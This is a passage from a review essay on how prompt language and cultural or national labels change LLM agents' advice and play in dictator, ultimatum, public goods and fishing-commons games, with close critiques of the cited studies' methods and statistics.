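The sales experiments also gave each agent its target price, but an agent acting for a real user may have to judge what a deal is worth. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money they would accept for putting up with an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language raised the amount, sometimes by a factor of about a hundred, with two exceptions, both in Chinese. Mixtral settled for between €1 and €10 in English but refused anything under €1,000 in Dutch. The cost of living does not explain the pattern, and a jump of this size looks more like a failure to judge the amount than a Dutch norm. The task involved no other player, but an agent that used such a valuation in a negotiation would turn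 down almost every reasonable offer.

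## Naming a culture or nationality in the prompt

A developer who wants an agent to suit Korean users can keep the prompt in English and add a cultural label such as "You are from Korea". A label is easier to test than a translation because only one sentence changes. But its effect depends entirely on what the model's training text associates with Koreans, and non-Koreans may have written much of that text.

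It also matters whether the label describes the user or the model. A user who writes "I am from Korea" is telling the model about themselves, while a developer who writes "You are from Korea" is telling it to act as a Korean would.

### An audit of advice in four conditions

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested both naming the user's country and changing the prompt's language. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave a degree course that one's parents chose. The dilemmas were in English or the user's native language, with or without the sentence "I am from [country]." Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist advice, which puts the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist advice).

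| Average score | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Native language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Naming a country in an English prompt made all three models' advice more collectivist. The audit measures these shifts with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores.

| Model | Naming the country, in English (d) | Native language, no country named (d) | Native language, country named (points) |
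|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.546 | −0.388 | −0.144 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.613 | −0.322 | +0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.211 | −0.750 | +0.139 |

The audit calls all three label effects large, although by the usual convention only values beyond 0.8 count as large. The estimates are also imprecise because each model answered the baseline prompt, in English with no label, only ten times. Claude's interval, −1.35 to 0.13, includes zero. The comparison is cleaner for Nigeria because all its prompts were in English. Its average score fell from 4.17 to about 3.8 when the user named the country.

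The last column shows the effect of language when the country is the same. The native language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Both shifts are small, and the evidence for them (p = 0.017 and 0.034) is modest given that the audit tested three models. GPT-5.4's shift was not significant, but it is too close to Gemini's to show that language has no effect on its advice.

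When the user named no country, prompts in the native language moved all three models in the collectivist direction, possibly because the language was then the only clue to where the user lived.

The audit measured advice rather than play in a game, so nobody lost money by following a recommendation and no other player responded. Collectivist advice also doesn't imply more cooperation in games, which usually involve strangers. The family-centred Machiguenga, for example, made some of the lowest offers in the field experiments.

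### Agents built from profiles of small-scale societies

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* provides the most direct evidence from games. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) It replaces the one-line label with a profile of a whole society and calls the result a "synthetic cultural agent".

A program searched Google for what characterises each of six societies and downloaded the top results, often from Wikipedia or National Geographic. It split the text into chunks of 2,000 words and selected the most relevant ones. GPT-4 used these to write a profile covering the society's economy, kinship, values and politics. GPT-3.5 then received the profile and an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe.

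Each agent played the dictator and ultimatum games with $10, described as a day's pay. The program proposed every amount from $0 to $10 in $1 steps and asked the agent for a yes or no, 100 times per amount, rather than asking it to name an amount. Responders also answered yes or no to every possible offer.

| Society | Offers that people refused in the field | Offers of 10 to 30% that the agent refused | Even splits that the agent refused |
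|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 0% | 73% | 39% |
| Tsimané | 0% | 68% | 41% |
| Orma | 4% | 72% | 46% |
| Machiguenga | 5% | 54% | 43% |
| Hadza | 24% | 77% | 17% |
| Yanomami | no data | 91% | 63% |

The paper concludes that the agents qualitatively resemble people. The Hadza results give this some support, since the Hadza refused the most offers in the field and their agent refused low offers more often than the agents for the other four groups with field data. But the agents' refusal rates are far from those of the people. The Tsimané accepted every offer, while their agent refused two in five even splits.

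The paper suggests that the profiles may reflect recent growth in markets and communities, which is associated with more refusals among people. Such growth would not explain the refusal of even splits, because people in large communities tend to hold out for an even split.

The proposers' offers seem to reflect GPT-3.5's default behaviour more than the six cultures. Every agent agreed to offer 60% at least as often as any other amount, and GPT-3.5 also favoured 60% without a profile. The Machiguenga agent agreed to offer 60% 75 times out of 100, although Machiguenga people most often offered 15%.

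In the dictator game, the agents together accepted only 178 of 6,600 proposed gifts. A human dictator has to settle on some amount, so an agent that rejects giving nothing, giving half and giving everything has not really played the game. The few differences between agents mostly concern giving nothing, which the Tsimané agent accepted 21 times and the Hadza agent 7 times. This suggests that the Tsimané are less generous than the Hadza, whereas in the field the Tsimané gave about 41% of the money and the Hadza between 20 and 30%.

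### Published results and the Yanomami case

Even a close match with the field results would not necessarily have shown that the agents could infer how a culture shapes a decision, because they might have been repeating published averages. Those results have been in print for years, so they may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, and the web search could have added them to a profile.

The Yanomami live in the Amazon forests of Brazil and Venezuela, and there are no published dictator or ultimatum experiments with them. The agent given a Yanomami profile is therefore a partial test of whether a profile changes a model's play only when there are published results to copy. This agent played differently from the others. As a dictator it agreed to only 4 of 1,100 proposed gifts, and as a proposer to only 73 of 1,100 offers, so a profile can change a model's play even without such results.

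But this does not show that the agent plays as Yanomami people would, because there is nothing to compare it with. The paper describes the agent's proposals as close to those of a purely selfish player. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but the agent refused to do so 99 times out of 100. The profile may simply have made the model say "no" more often.

The other five societies provide better evidence on whether GPT-3.5 copied the published results, and they suggest that it did not simply recall them. If it had, the Tsimané and Aché agents would have accepted nearly all offers. The results may still have been in the model's training data without affecting its answers. The paper proposes a stronger test, which is to run the agents before the field experiment.

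Two of the same researchers later tried to control what a model learns about a country. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) first identified each of 16 countries only by name in prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, then scored the model's answers to nine survey questions about trust. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the countries' trust scores in the Global Preferences Survey, an international study of traits such as trust and altruism (rank correlation −0.07, interval −0.55 to 0.45).

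They then trained a small add-on to the model for each country. The training text was the same for all countries, and the only national information was whether the country scored above or below zero on trust and five other traits. Mexico and Russia are below zero on all six, so they had identical training labels. With no country named in the prompt, the new trust scores correlated at 0.74 with those in the Global Preferences Survey. The new scores correlated at only 0.32 with how people in these countries had answered the same nine questions, with an interval that includes zero.

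So the add-ons kept the information the researchers had put in, but there is no clear evidence that they made the model answer like people from those countries. Leaving out the country's name also does not remove any survey results the model read in its original training.

### Cultural prompting in surveys

Most research on naming a culture or nationality in the prompt, which researchers call cultural prompting, uses surveys instead of games. An early example, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), found that five popular models answered much like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that cultural prompting could reproduce real differences between cultures.

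*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared the effects of cultural labels in the prompt with those of the prompt's language, for the United States and China. Two DeepSeek models and four GPT models took a standard 24-question survey that yields six national scores, such as individualism, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. A model's distance from a country is the sum of the six differences between their scores. This table sums all six models' distances from China.

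| Distance from China | No label | Chinese label |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 1,350 | 948 |
| Chinese prompt | 1,145 | 1,059 |

The label brought the models' scores closer to China's than prompting in Chinese did, and it had the most effect in English prompts. Even so, both models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, stayed closer to the United States than to China in every condition. GPT-5 also started close to the United States and never came near China's scores.

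A larger survey experiment supports the first of these results. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked ten models 63 questions in 11 languages. Specifying a cultural perspective in the prompt improved the match with people's answers more than using that culture's language did. Doing both was no better than specifying the perspective in English. Whatever the prompt, the models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

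Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, offer a likely reason why labels have more effect. Models often give English-centred answers even in other languages, but explicitly naming the culture brings out local knowledge they already have.

However, a model may know what people in a country value without acting on it. Luther and Brown reworded their questions to ask about "the average person", so their survey partly tests what a model knows about other people. A model could answer it well and still contribute the same amount in a public goods game whichever culture or nationality the prompt names.

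### A native-speaker persona or the language itself

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tests whether telling a model in English that it is a native speaker of another language, such as Korean or Arabic, is a good substitute for prompting it in that language. If it were, researchers could run every experiment in English. Won and Hu asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for advice on 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum.

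In one condition, each model read and answered the question in one of 12 other languages, and the researchers translated the answer back into English. In the other, it read the question in English and answered in English as if it were a native speaker of that language. The models also had to choose whether to confront the problem directly, withdraw from it, or redirect it, for instance by seeking a compromise.

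| Recommended action (%) | English, no persona | English, native-speaker persona | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Withdraw | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Redirect | 52.0 | 53.4 | 57.6 |

The persona reduced confrontation by 1.8 percentage points, only about a third of the 5.3-point reduction from the language. With a persona, the models also used more positive and friendly words, but gave less concrete advice and paid less attention to the other person's feelings. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the difference in recommended actions, because the difference had the same direction in all 12 languages when Won and Hu looked only at the most accurate translations.

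Language had more effect than the label in Won and Hu's study, the reverse of the result in the surveys. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. The surveys asked about national values, so a model could draw on what it had read about a country. Won and Hu asked for help with a personal problem, and their persona named a language but not a country.

Won and Hu had no answers from native speakers to compare, so their results can't show which method is more authentic. But the two are not interchangeable. In the second-hand sales described earlier, for example, Korean-speaking sellers conceded more than English-speaking ones. We don't know whether English-speaking sellers with a Korean persona would do the same, but this would be fairly easy to test.

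### Which people do the models resemble?

Some researchers claim more broadly that models play like people in general when the prompt names no culture or nationality. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, compared three small open models with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014. The visitors played for lottery tickets. Their average age was 31, and nearly two thirds were women.

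The experiment had 121 one-round games with different payoffs. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, while in others even a selfish player did best by cooperating. Llama 3.1 8B tended to cooperate more in the games where the visitors cooperated more (a correlation of 0.89), but it cooperated less often overall, at 40% compared with their 48%. The correlation with the visitors was 0.70 for Mistral and 0.79 for Qwen. Qwen's choices correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium (0.93), in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The title's claim therefore holds for one of the three models.

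The result also depends on the procedure. When Llama gave only its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The pattern seen in humans appeared after the researchers asked for long, step-by-step answers and used Qwen to discard those with faulty logic. They also kept rewording the instructions until the models' answers seemed plausible. These steps may have removed real mistakes, but each one also gave the researchers another chance to bring the results closer to the human data.

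Cera Palatsi and colleagues also address the objection that the models had memorised the experiment. They avoided words such as "cooperate" and "opponent", which seemed to trigger familiar textbook scenarios. They then had Llama play 320 further games with payoffs that the festival visitors had never faced, and preregistered a plan for testing its predictions on people. Llama cannot have memorised human results for these games because none exist, but its predictions also remain untested. Memory could still partly explain the match on the original 121 games.

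None of this links Llama to a culture. The prompt named no country, and the only people it was compared with were a crowd at one event in one city. Since national cooperation rates differed widely in the 125-country survey, a model that resembles people in one place may differ greatly from people in another.

The same problem affects much of this research. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games. One benchmark pools data from 88,595 players on MobLab, an online platform, and another takes its human figures from earlier literature. A model could match either without playing like the people of any particular society.

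### Stereotypes and lost variation

Naming a nationality in the prompt can make a model's answers reflect a common image of the country rather than the values of its people. Japan may be the clearest example in Jeripity Venkata's audit. When users said in English that they were from Japan, the advice scored 3.50, as collectivist as the advice for users from China and Mexico. But Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries by the audit's own measure, which is based on the World Values Survey. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have learned an outdated stereotype.

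That is plausible, but the measure has a problem. Japan ranks first largely because it has the highest possible score, 5.00, on divorce and on religion. According to the audit, these scores are average answers, so every Japanese respondent would have to have given the same extreme answer. The scores were probably scaled in some other way. If so, the audit's headline figure, that advice is 0.76 points more individualist than local values, is also unreliable.

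Labels can also produce answers that are generically Western rather than specific to the named country. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown gave eight models labels for six countries. Seven moved closer to the named countries overall, while Llama 3.1 moved further away. But with a French label, all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 60 points from the American scores and 209 from the French ones.

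Even an accurate label would describe only an average. In the field experiments, most of the variation in offers was between people in the same society. The synthetic cultural agents had one profile per society, so asking the same "representative member" 100 times did not capture that variation. Won and Hu note a similar limitation in their own personas, which ignore region, class, age and gender.

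This problem may be worse in more capable models. Teo describes earlier research in which models look human on average but become more deterministic as they improve. A model that matches the average of the festival visitors may not behave like any of them, because the visitors chose in different ways. The original researchers sorted them into groups: 30% seemed to avoid ending up behind the other player, 21% guarded against the worst outcome, 20% aimed for the best one, 17% always cooperated, and 12% followed no clear rule.

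Researchers can restore some of the variation by describing individuals instead of groups. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) reports that personas based on 21 behavioural indicators brought models closer to human play in the ultimatum game, mainly for responders. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers needed a mixture of 52% selfish agents, 32% who maximised the total payoff and 15% who disliked inequality to reproduce human choices. To compare cultures, researchers would need to know how this mixture differs between societies, and a country's name alone does not provide that information.

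## How language model agents punish

In the 16-city experiment, the option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did not change them in Muscat. A model that had learned how these societies cooperate should show some of that difference when its prompt changes from English to Arabic. Nobody appears to have run a punishment game on models in several languages, but the single-language experiments show how agents punish and what a multilingual test would have to get right.

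### The 16-city rules on Qwen models

Teo added the punishment stage to the public goods game for the Qwen 2.5 models, which have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Teo reports that punishment raised people's last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but the agents' contributions fell at every model size.

The table also gives the targeting slope, which is the change in punishment a player receives for each extra token it contributes. The slope is negative if a group mainly punishes free riders and positive if it mainly punishes generous members.

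| Parameters (billions) | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
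| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The agents' contributions had less room to rise than people's did. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed 15.56 tokens in the last round without punishment, so its contribution could have risen by at most 4.44. But that doesn't explain why contributions fell. Teo gives no margins of error for the changes, and the smallest ones may be due to chance.

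Another possible reason is that none of the contribution prompts Teo prints mentions that punishment will follow. If the agents saw nothing else, they could not respond to the threat of punishment, which seems to have mattered a great deal in the 16 cities.

### What a positive slope means

At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received clearly more punishment. Teo compares this to antisocial punishment in people. But punishment barely changed with contribution at 3 billion parameters, and at 32 billion agents mostly punished low contributors. At 7 billion, higher contributors received more punishment over the whole game but less in the first round. Teo therefore treats the pattern as a secondary observation that needs replication.

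Even a stable positive slope would not match the human pattern. The slope relates punishment only to how much the target gave, not to whether the target gave more than the punisher. When Andrews analyzed the 16-city data by the target's contribution alone, generous players did not receive significantly more punishment in any city, not even Athens or Riyadh.

A model could also produce a positive slope without singling out generous players. The punishment prompt lists what the other members put in, for example 14, 8 and 11 tokens, and asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each member. A small model that tends to write larger numbers beside larger numbers would seem to punish the most generous member. So would a model that mistook the points for a reward. A simple check would be to list what each member kept instead (6, 12 and 9 tokens), so the lowest contributor has the largest number. If the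 model then punished that member most, it would probably be matching its answers to the size of the numbers in the prompt.

Teo also looked for revenge, one possible motive for antisocial punishment in people. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12. Teo concludes that the agents do not retaliate. However, the printed punishment prompt shows only the current round's contributions, so agents that saw only this prompt could not have known whether they had been punished.

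### Four words for the same sanction

Teo also changed the word for the sanction while keeping its cost and effect the same. The figures below are contributions in the last round. The figures for "deduction" are identical to the main results above, so the main comparison evidently used that word.

| Parameters (billions) | No punishment stage | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
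| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

"Punishment", the harshest of the four words, produced the highest contributions at three model sizes and the lowest at 7 billion parameters. Teo concludes that contributions fall because of the sanction's economic cost, whatever the word. But the cost is the same in all four versions, and the 14-billion model contributed 4.8 tokens more with "punishment" than with "points". Adding the deduction stage changed that model's contributions by only 2.2 tokens. With "fee", the 7-billion model contributed slightly more than it did without sanctions.

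The targeting slope also changed substantially with the word, although Teo does not report a slope for each one. A translator has to choose such a word in every language, and one choice may sound like a fine and another like revenge. A difference between Greek and English play could therefore be attributed to language only if it were larger than the differences between several reasonable wordings within each language.

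### Choosing a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to join a group that could punish its members. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, members could spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

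The researchers compared ordinary LLMs with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

| Player | Mean contribution | Chose the group with sanctions (%) | Free riding (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
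| People | 18.3 | 92.9 (final rounds) | near 0 (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 0.08 |
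| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 0.60 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others, and o1-mini gave little or nothing in most rounds. One o1-mini agent began in the group with sanctions and contributed 10 tokens, but the others punished it so heavily that it lost about 11 tokens that round. The punishment drove it to the group without sanctions, where it contributed nothing. Its written reasons were that free riding had been profitable and that nobody there could punish it.

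Reasoning didn't always lead to free riding in this experiment. At low and medium reasoning, o3-mini rarely free-rode and mostly contributed a fixed amount, about half its tokens. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each. All the reasoning models were from OpenAI, and the experiment ended in March 2025.

Every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. Llama reached the human level of contributions almost entirely through rewards, often by rewarding all members equally. Equal rewards give nobody a reason to contribute more, so Llama's agents may have been willing to contribute anyway.

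Piedrahita and colleagues also retold the game as a "community project" in which "community members" make "investments". In this version, o1-mini free-rode in 45.7% of its decisions instead of 69.3%, but it chose the group with sanctions about as often as before (28.6%). Llama's behaviour barely changed. The researchers conclude that the framing did not change the core behaviour. The drop for o1-mini is large, but it comes from one run of seven agents, and other single runs with changed payoffs gave free-riding rates between 51% and 91%.

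Besides renaming things, the story also told agents that their earnings depend on how well the group collaborates, and that punishment is for members who don't invest enough. The original prompt left agents to decide whom to punish. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a purely local framing, such as calling the pot a *harambee* for Kenyan users.

### Newer models and other punishment games

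*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used the 16-city payoffs with open models small enough to run on one graphics card, including the newer Qwen3 family. Punishment significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of the tokens an agent received. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions (a rank correlation of −0.84). Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

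Bin Tareaf infers that agents react to punishment in the opposite way to people. The correlation between punishment and falling contributions fits that inference, but agents may also punish more because their group's contributions are collapsing. Researchers could test which explanation is right by punishing some agents at random and measuring what they contribute next.

How readily models punish differs greatly between games. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults in a game where a bystander can pay to take away all the earnings of someone who divided 30 points unfairly. All four models punished more often than people. They accepted an equal split but usually punished a split of 16 to 14, and the cost of punishing affected them less than it affected people. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. Asking agents to report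 their emotions first also increased punishment, so adding a questionnaire to a game can change the result.

How much agents punish also depends on the model's developer. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes earlier work in which Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

The closest evidence for more recent commercial models comes from their predictions about how people punish. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, how observers would react to 450 everyday breaches of social norms. The models predicted more gossip, confrontation and other sanctions than human raters did. A model that predicts punishment might contribute more to avoid it or punish more itself, but the study included no choices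 in which a model had to give something up.

### A punishment game in the languages of the 16 cities

The closest multilingual results to a test of punishment are the refusals in Sinha and colleagues' ultimatum games, though many of those refusals only prolonged the bargaining. A proper test could translate the 16-city game into the cities' roughly nine main languages. The table groups the human results by language.

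| Language | Cities | Change in contributions with punishment (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| English | Boston, Melbourne, Nottingham | +8.1 to +9.2 |
| Korean | Seoul | +6.8 |
| German | Zurich, St. Gallen, Bonn | +5.3 to +6.9 |
| Danish | Copenhagen | +6.2 |
| Chinese | Chengdu | +5.9 |
| Russian | Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk | +0.3 to +2.4 |
| Turkish | Istanbul | +1.7 |
| Arabic | Muscat, Riyadh | −0.7 to −0.1 |
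| Greek | Athens | −0.7 |

Cities that share a language differ by at most 2.1 tokens, compared with 9.9 across all 16, so language is a workable stand-in for society in this dataset. Dnipropetrovsk could also be matched with Ukrainian. The main comparison would be between these changes and the model's own, which requires running the game with and without punishment in every language. With only nine languages, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

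An agent that doesn't fully understand the Greek prompt might punish almost at random and so falsely appear to reproduce the widely spread punishment in Athens. Models are also usually most proficient in English, the language in which punishment worked best among people. To check comprehension, each agent should first work out the earnings in a few sample rounds. Swapping languages and labels, for instance by writing in English to an agent described as a student in Athens, would help separate the effects of language and culture.

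The prompts would have to tell agents what the students knew: that punishment follows, how much they have received, and that nobody learns who punished them. Anonymity also affects how often models punish. In simulations reported in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8% of agents punished a selfish player when others could see them do it, and 48.9% did when others could not.

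Researchers could compare whom agents punish by showing every agent the same invented groups, such as three members who gave 20, 10 and 0 tokens. Otherwise, if an agent's partners all contribute 10 tokens when the game is played in Turkish, that agent never meets a free rider. Bin Tareaf found this problem in the ultimatum game, where most models never faced the informative offers, and solved it with a fixed list of offers. A separate test could record how much an agent contributes after a punishment of known size.

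It would also help to know what contributions agents consider typical and acceptable in each language. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, asked agents both questions after every round. Asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model, so they should go to separate copies of the agents.

The language of a prompt may matter most when its wording is neutral. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that models' moral ratings in nine languages differed more when a story only hinted at institutional wrongdoing than when it described it openly. Similarly, a prompt that states what a fair contribution is could hide differences between languages that would otherwise appear.

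The comparison should also include earnings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 7,100 people under 360 versions of the rules. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. Agents could match the students' contributions in every language and still punish so heavily that their groups earned less.

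## Groups of agents that talk or evolve

Most of the games so far end after a few rounds, and each new game starts from the same position. Deployed agents may instead share a resource that can run out, talk to each other for months, or copy strategies from earlier agents. Under these conditions, a small effect of the prompt's language on one agent's cooperation may grow, disappear or reverse.

GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), shows how a difference in cooperation could grow. Five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishing ends permanently. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock.

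In an invented example, agents each take 9 tons a month when prompted in one language and 11 in another. At 9 tons, the lake refills every month, and each agent has 108 tons after a year. At 11 tons, the lake starts the second month with 90 tons, the third with 70 and the fourth with 30, which the agents use up. Each ends with 39 tons, just over a third of what agents get by taking 9 tons a month.

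Talking could cancel this difference if one agent proposes a limit of 10 tons and the others keep to it. Talking could also reverse a language effect. If agents accept the first proposal more readily in one language, using that language helps the group when the first speaker suggests 10 tons but ruins it when the first speaker suggests 15.

Some gaps between languages grew during play in the experiments above, including those in Eom and Khandwekar's second-hand sales and in the public goods games in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*.

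### The lake in Japanese

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishing game with Japanese instructions in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They expected more cooperation because people often describe Japanese culture as collectivist. Efficiency in the table is the total catch as a percentage of 120 tons per agent (10 tons a month for a year).

| Model | Months survived, English | Months survived, Japanese | Efficiency, English | Efficiency, Japanese |
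|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 99.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 11 | 59.4 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 1 | 16.7 | 17.8 |

Curvo and colleagues conclude that Japanese made no significant difference, which fits the survival times. GPT-4o's survival time in Japanese is one month short of 12, but this may be a reporting error. The lake cannot collapse without overfishing, and the results show no overfishing by GPT-4o in Japanese. A figure caption also gives GPT-4o's survival as 12 months.

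The efficiency results fit the conclusion less well. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3's efficiency fell by 28 points and GPT-4o's rose by 13. Both models' results varied by only about half a point between runs in English, so chance probably doesn't explain these changes unless play was far more erratic in Japanese. But Curvo and colleagues don't report how much the Japanese runs varied, and they give no significance test. They made only three or five runs per model (the paper gives both figures), and a separate table lists DeepSeek-V3's fall as 19.3 points.

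Neither change is simply a rise or fall in cooperation. DeepSeek-V3's agents caught almost 10 tons a month in English and about 7 in Japanese, without overfishing in either language. Catching less in Japanese helped nobody, because the lake cannot hold more than 100 tons of fish. GPT-4o's agents were more cautious than DeepSeek-V3's in English, catching about 6 tons a month, and they caught more in Japanese.

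With GPT-4o-mini, the lake collapsed in the first month in both English and Japanese, but the agents behaved differently. In English, each of the five agents took 20 tons, which emptied the lake before anyone could speak. In Japanese, their catches were much less equal, and the overfishing score was 60, compared with 100 in English.

The translation is another weak point. Curvo and colleagues translated the text with DeepL, and a non-native speaker of Japanese checked part of it. If a translated phrase made the warning about depletion sound sterner, that could explain DeepSeek-V3's smaller catches, but not GPT-4o's larger ones.

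Changes to the wording within English had larger effects on survival. Adding a sentence that told agents how much they could take before the stock would shrink extended GPT-4o-mini's survival from 1 month to 12 and raised GPT-4o's efficiency to 96.6. GPT-4o-mini also lasted 12 months when the story was about housemates taking out rubbish, a scenario that Curvo and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishing game.

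### Messages between agents

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in one group. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took 20 tons in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit of 10 tons. These groups survived the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived the year, and with three, the lake collapsed in the first month. Other agents might also be able to persuade an agent that overfishes because of its prompt's language, but only if the lake survives until their first conversation.

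Persuasion doesn't always keep the lake's fish stock from collapsing. When the other four agents were GPT-4 Turbo, which never overfished on its own, the stock collapsed after about four months.

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested whether messages between agents amplify the effects of the prompt's language. They had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. In half of the games, each agent sent one message before every choice. The agents played 4,320 games of the prisoner's dilemma, half with one round and half with ten.

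| Effect of allowing messages | English | Arabic | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prisoner's dilemma | Lower penalties in most settings | Lower penalties | Higher penalties |
| GPT-4o, prisoner's dilemma | Slightly higher penalties | Slightly higher penalties | Slightly higher penalties |
| Llama, Battle of the Sexes | Often slightly lower rewards | Often slightly lower rewards | Equal or higher rewards |

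For Llama in the prisoner's dilemma, messages seem to have narrowed the gap between languages. Without messages, its penalties were lowest in Vietnamese. Messages raised the Vietnamese penalties and mostly lowered those in the other two languages, but the Vietnamese penalties were still the lowest.

Llama showed the opposite pattern in the Battle of the Sexes, where messages helped in Vietnamese and often hurt slightly in English and Arabic. These results are less certain because they come from only a third as many games. Still, they count against the idea that agents simply communicate better in one language than in another, since better communication should help in both types of game.

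Messages also helped Llama's agents keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Without them, the agents defected more after the first round. GPT-4o's agents gradually defected more with or without messages.

The Arabic result needs particular caution. The Arabic template distributed with FAIRGAME mixes up penalties and rewards, as described earlier, and Buscemi and colleagues may have used it. If so, talking may have helped the agents agree on what the numbers meant, since "penalty" was among the most frequent words in the Arabic messages. That would improve their play without changing their willingness to cooperate.

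### Strategies that evolve

Agents can also influence later generations that inherit their strategies. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) simulates 50 GPT-4o agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each agent's strategy is written in English, French or Hindi, and the strategies replicate and mutate over 100 generations.

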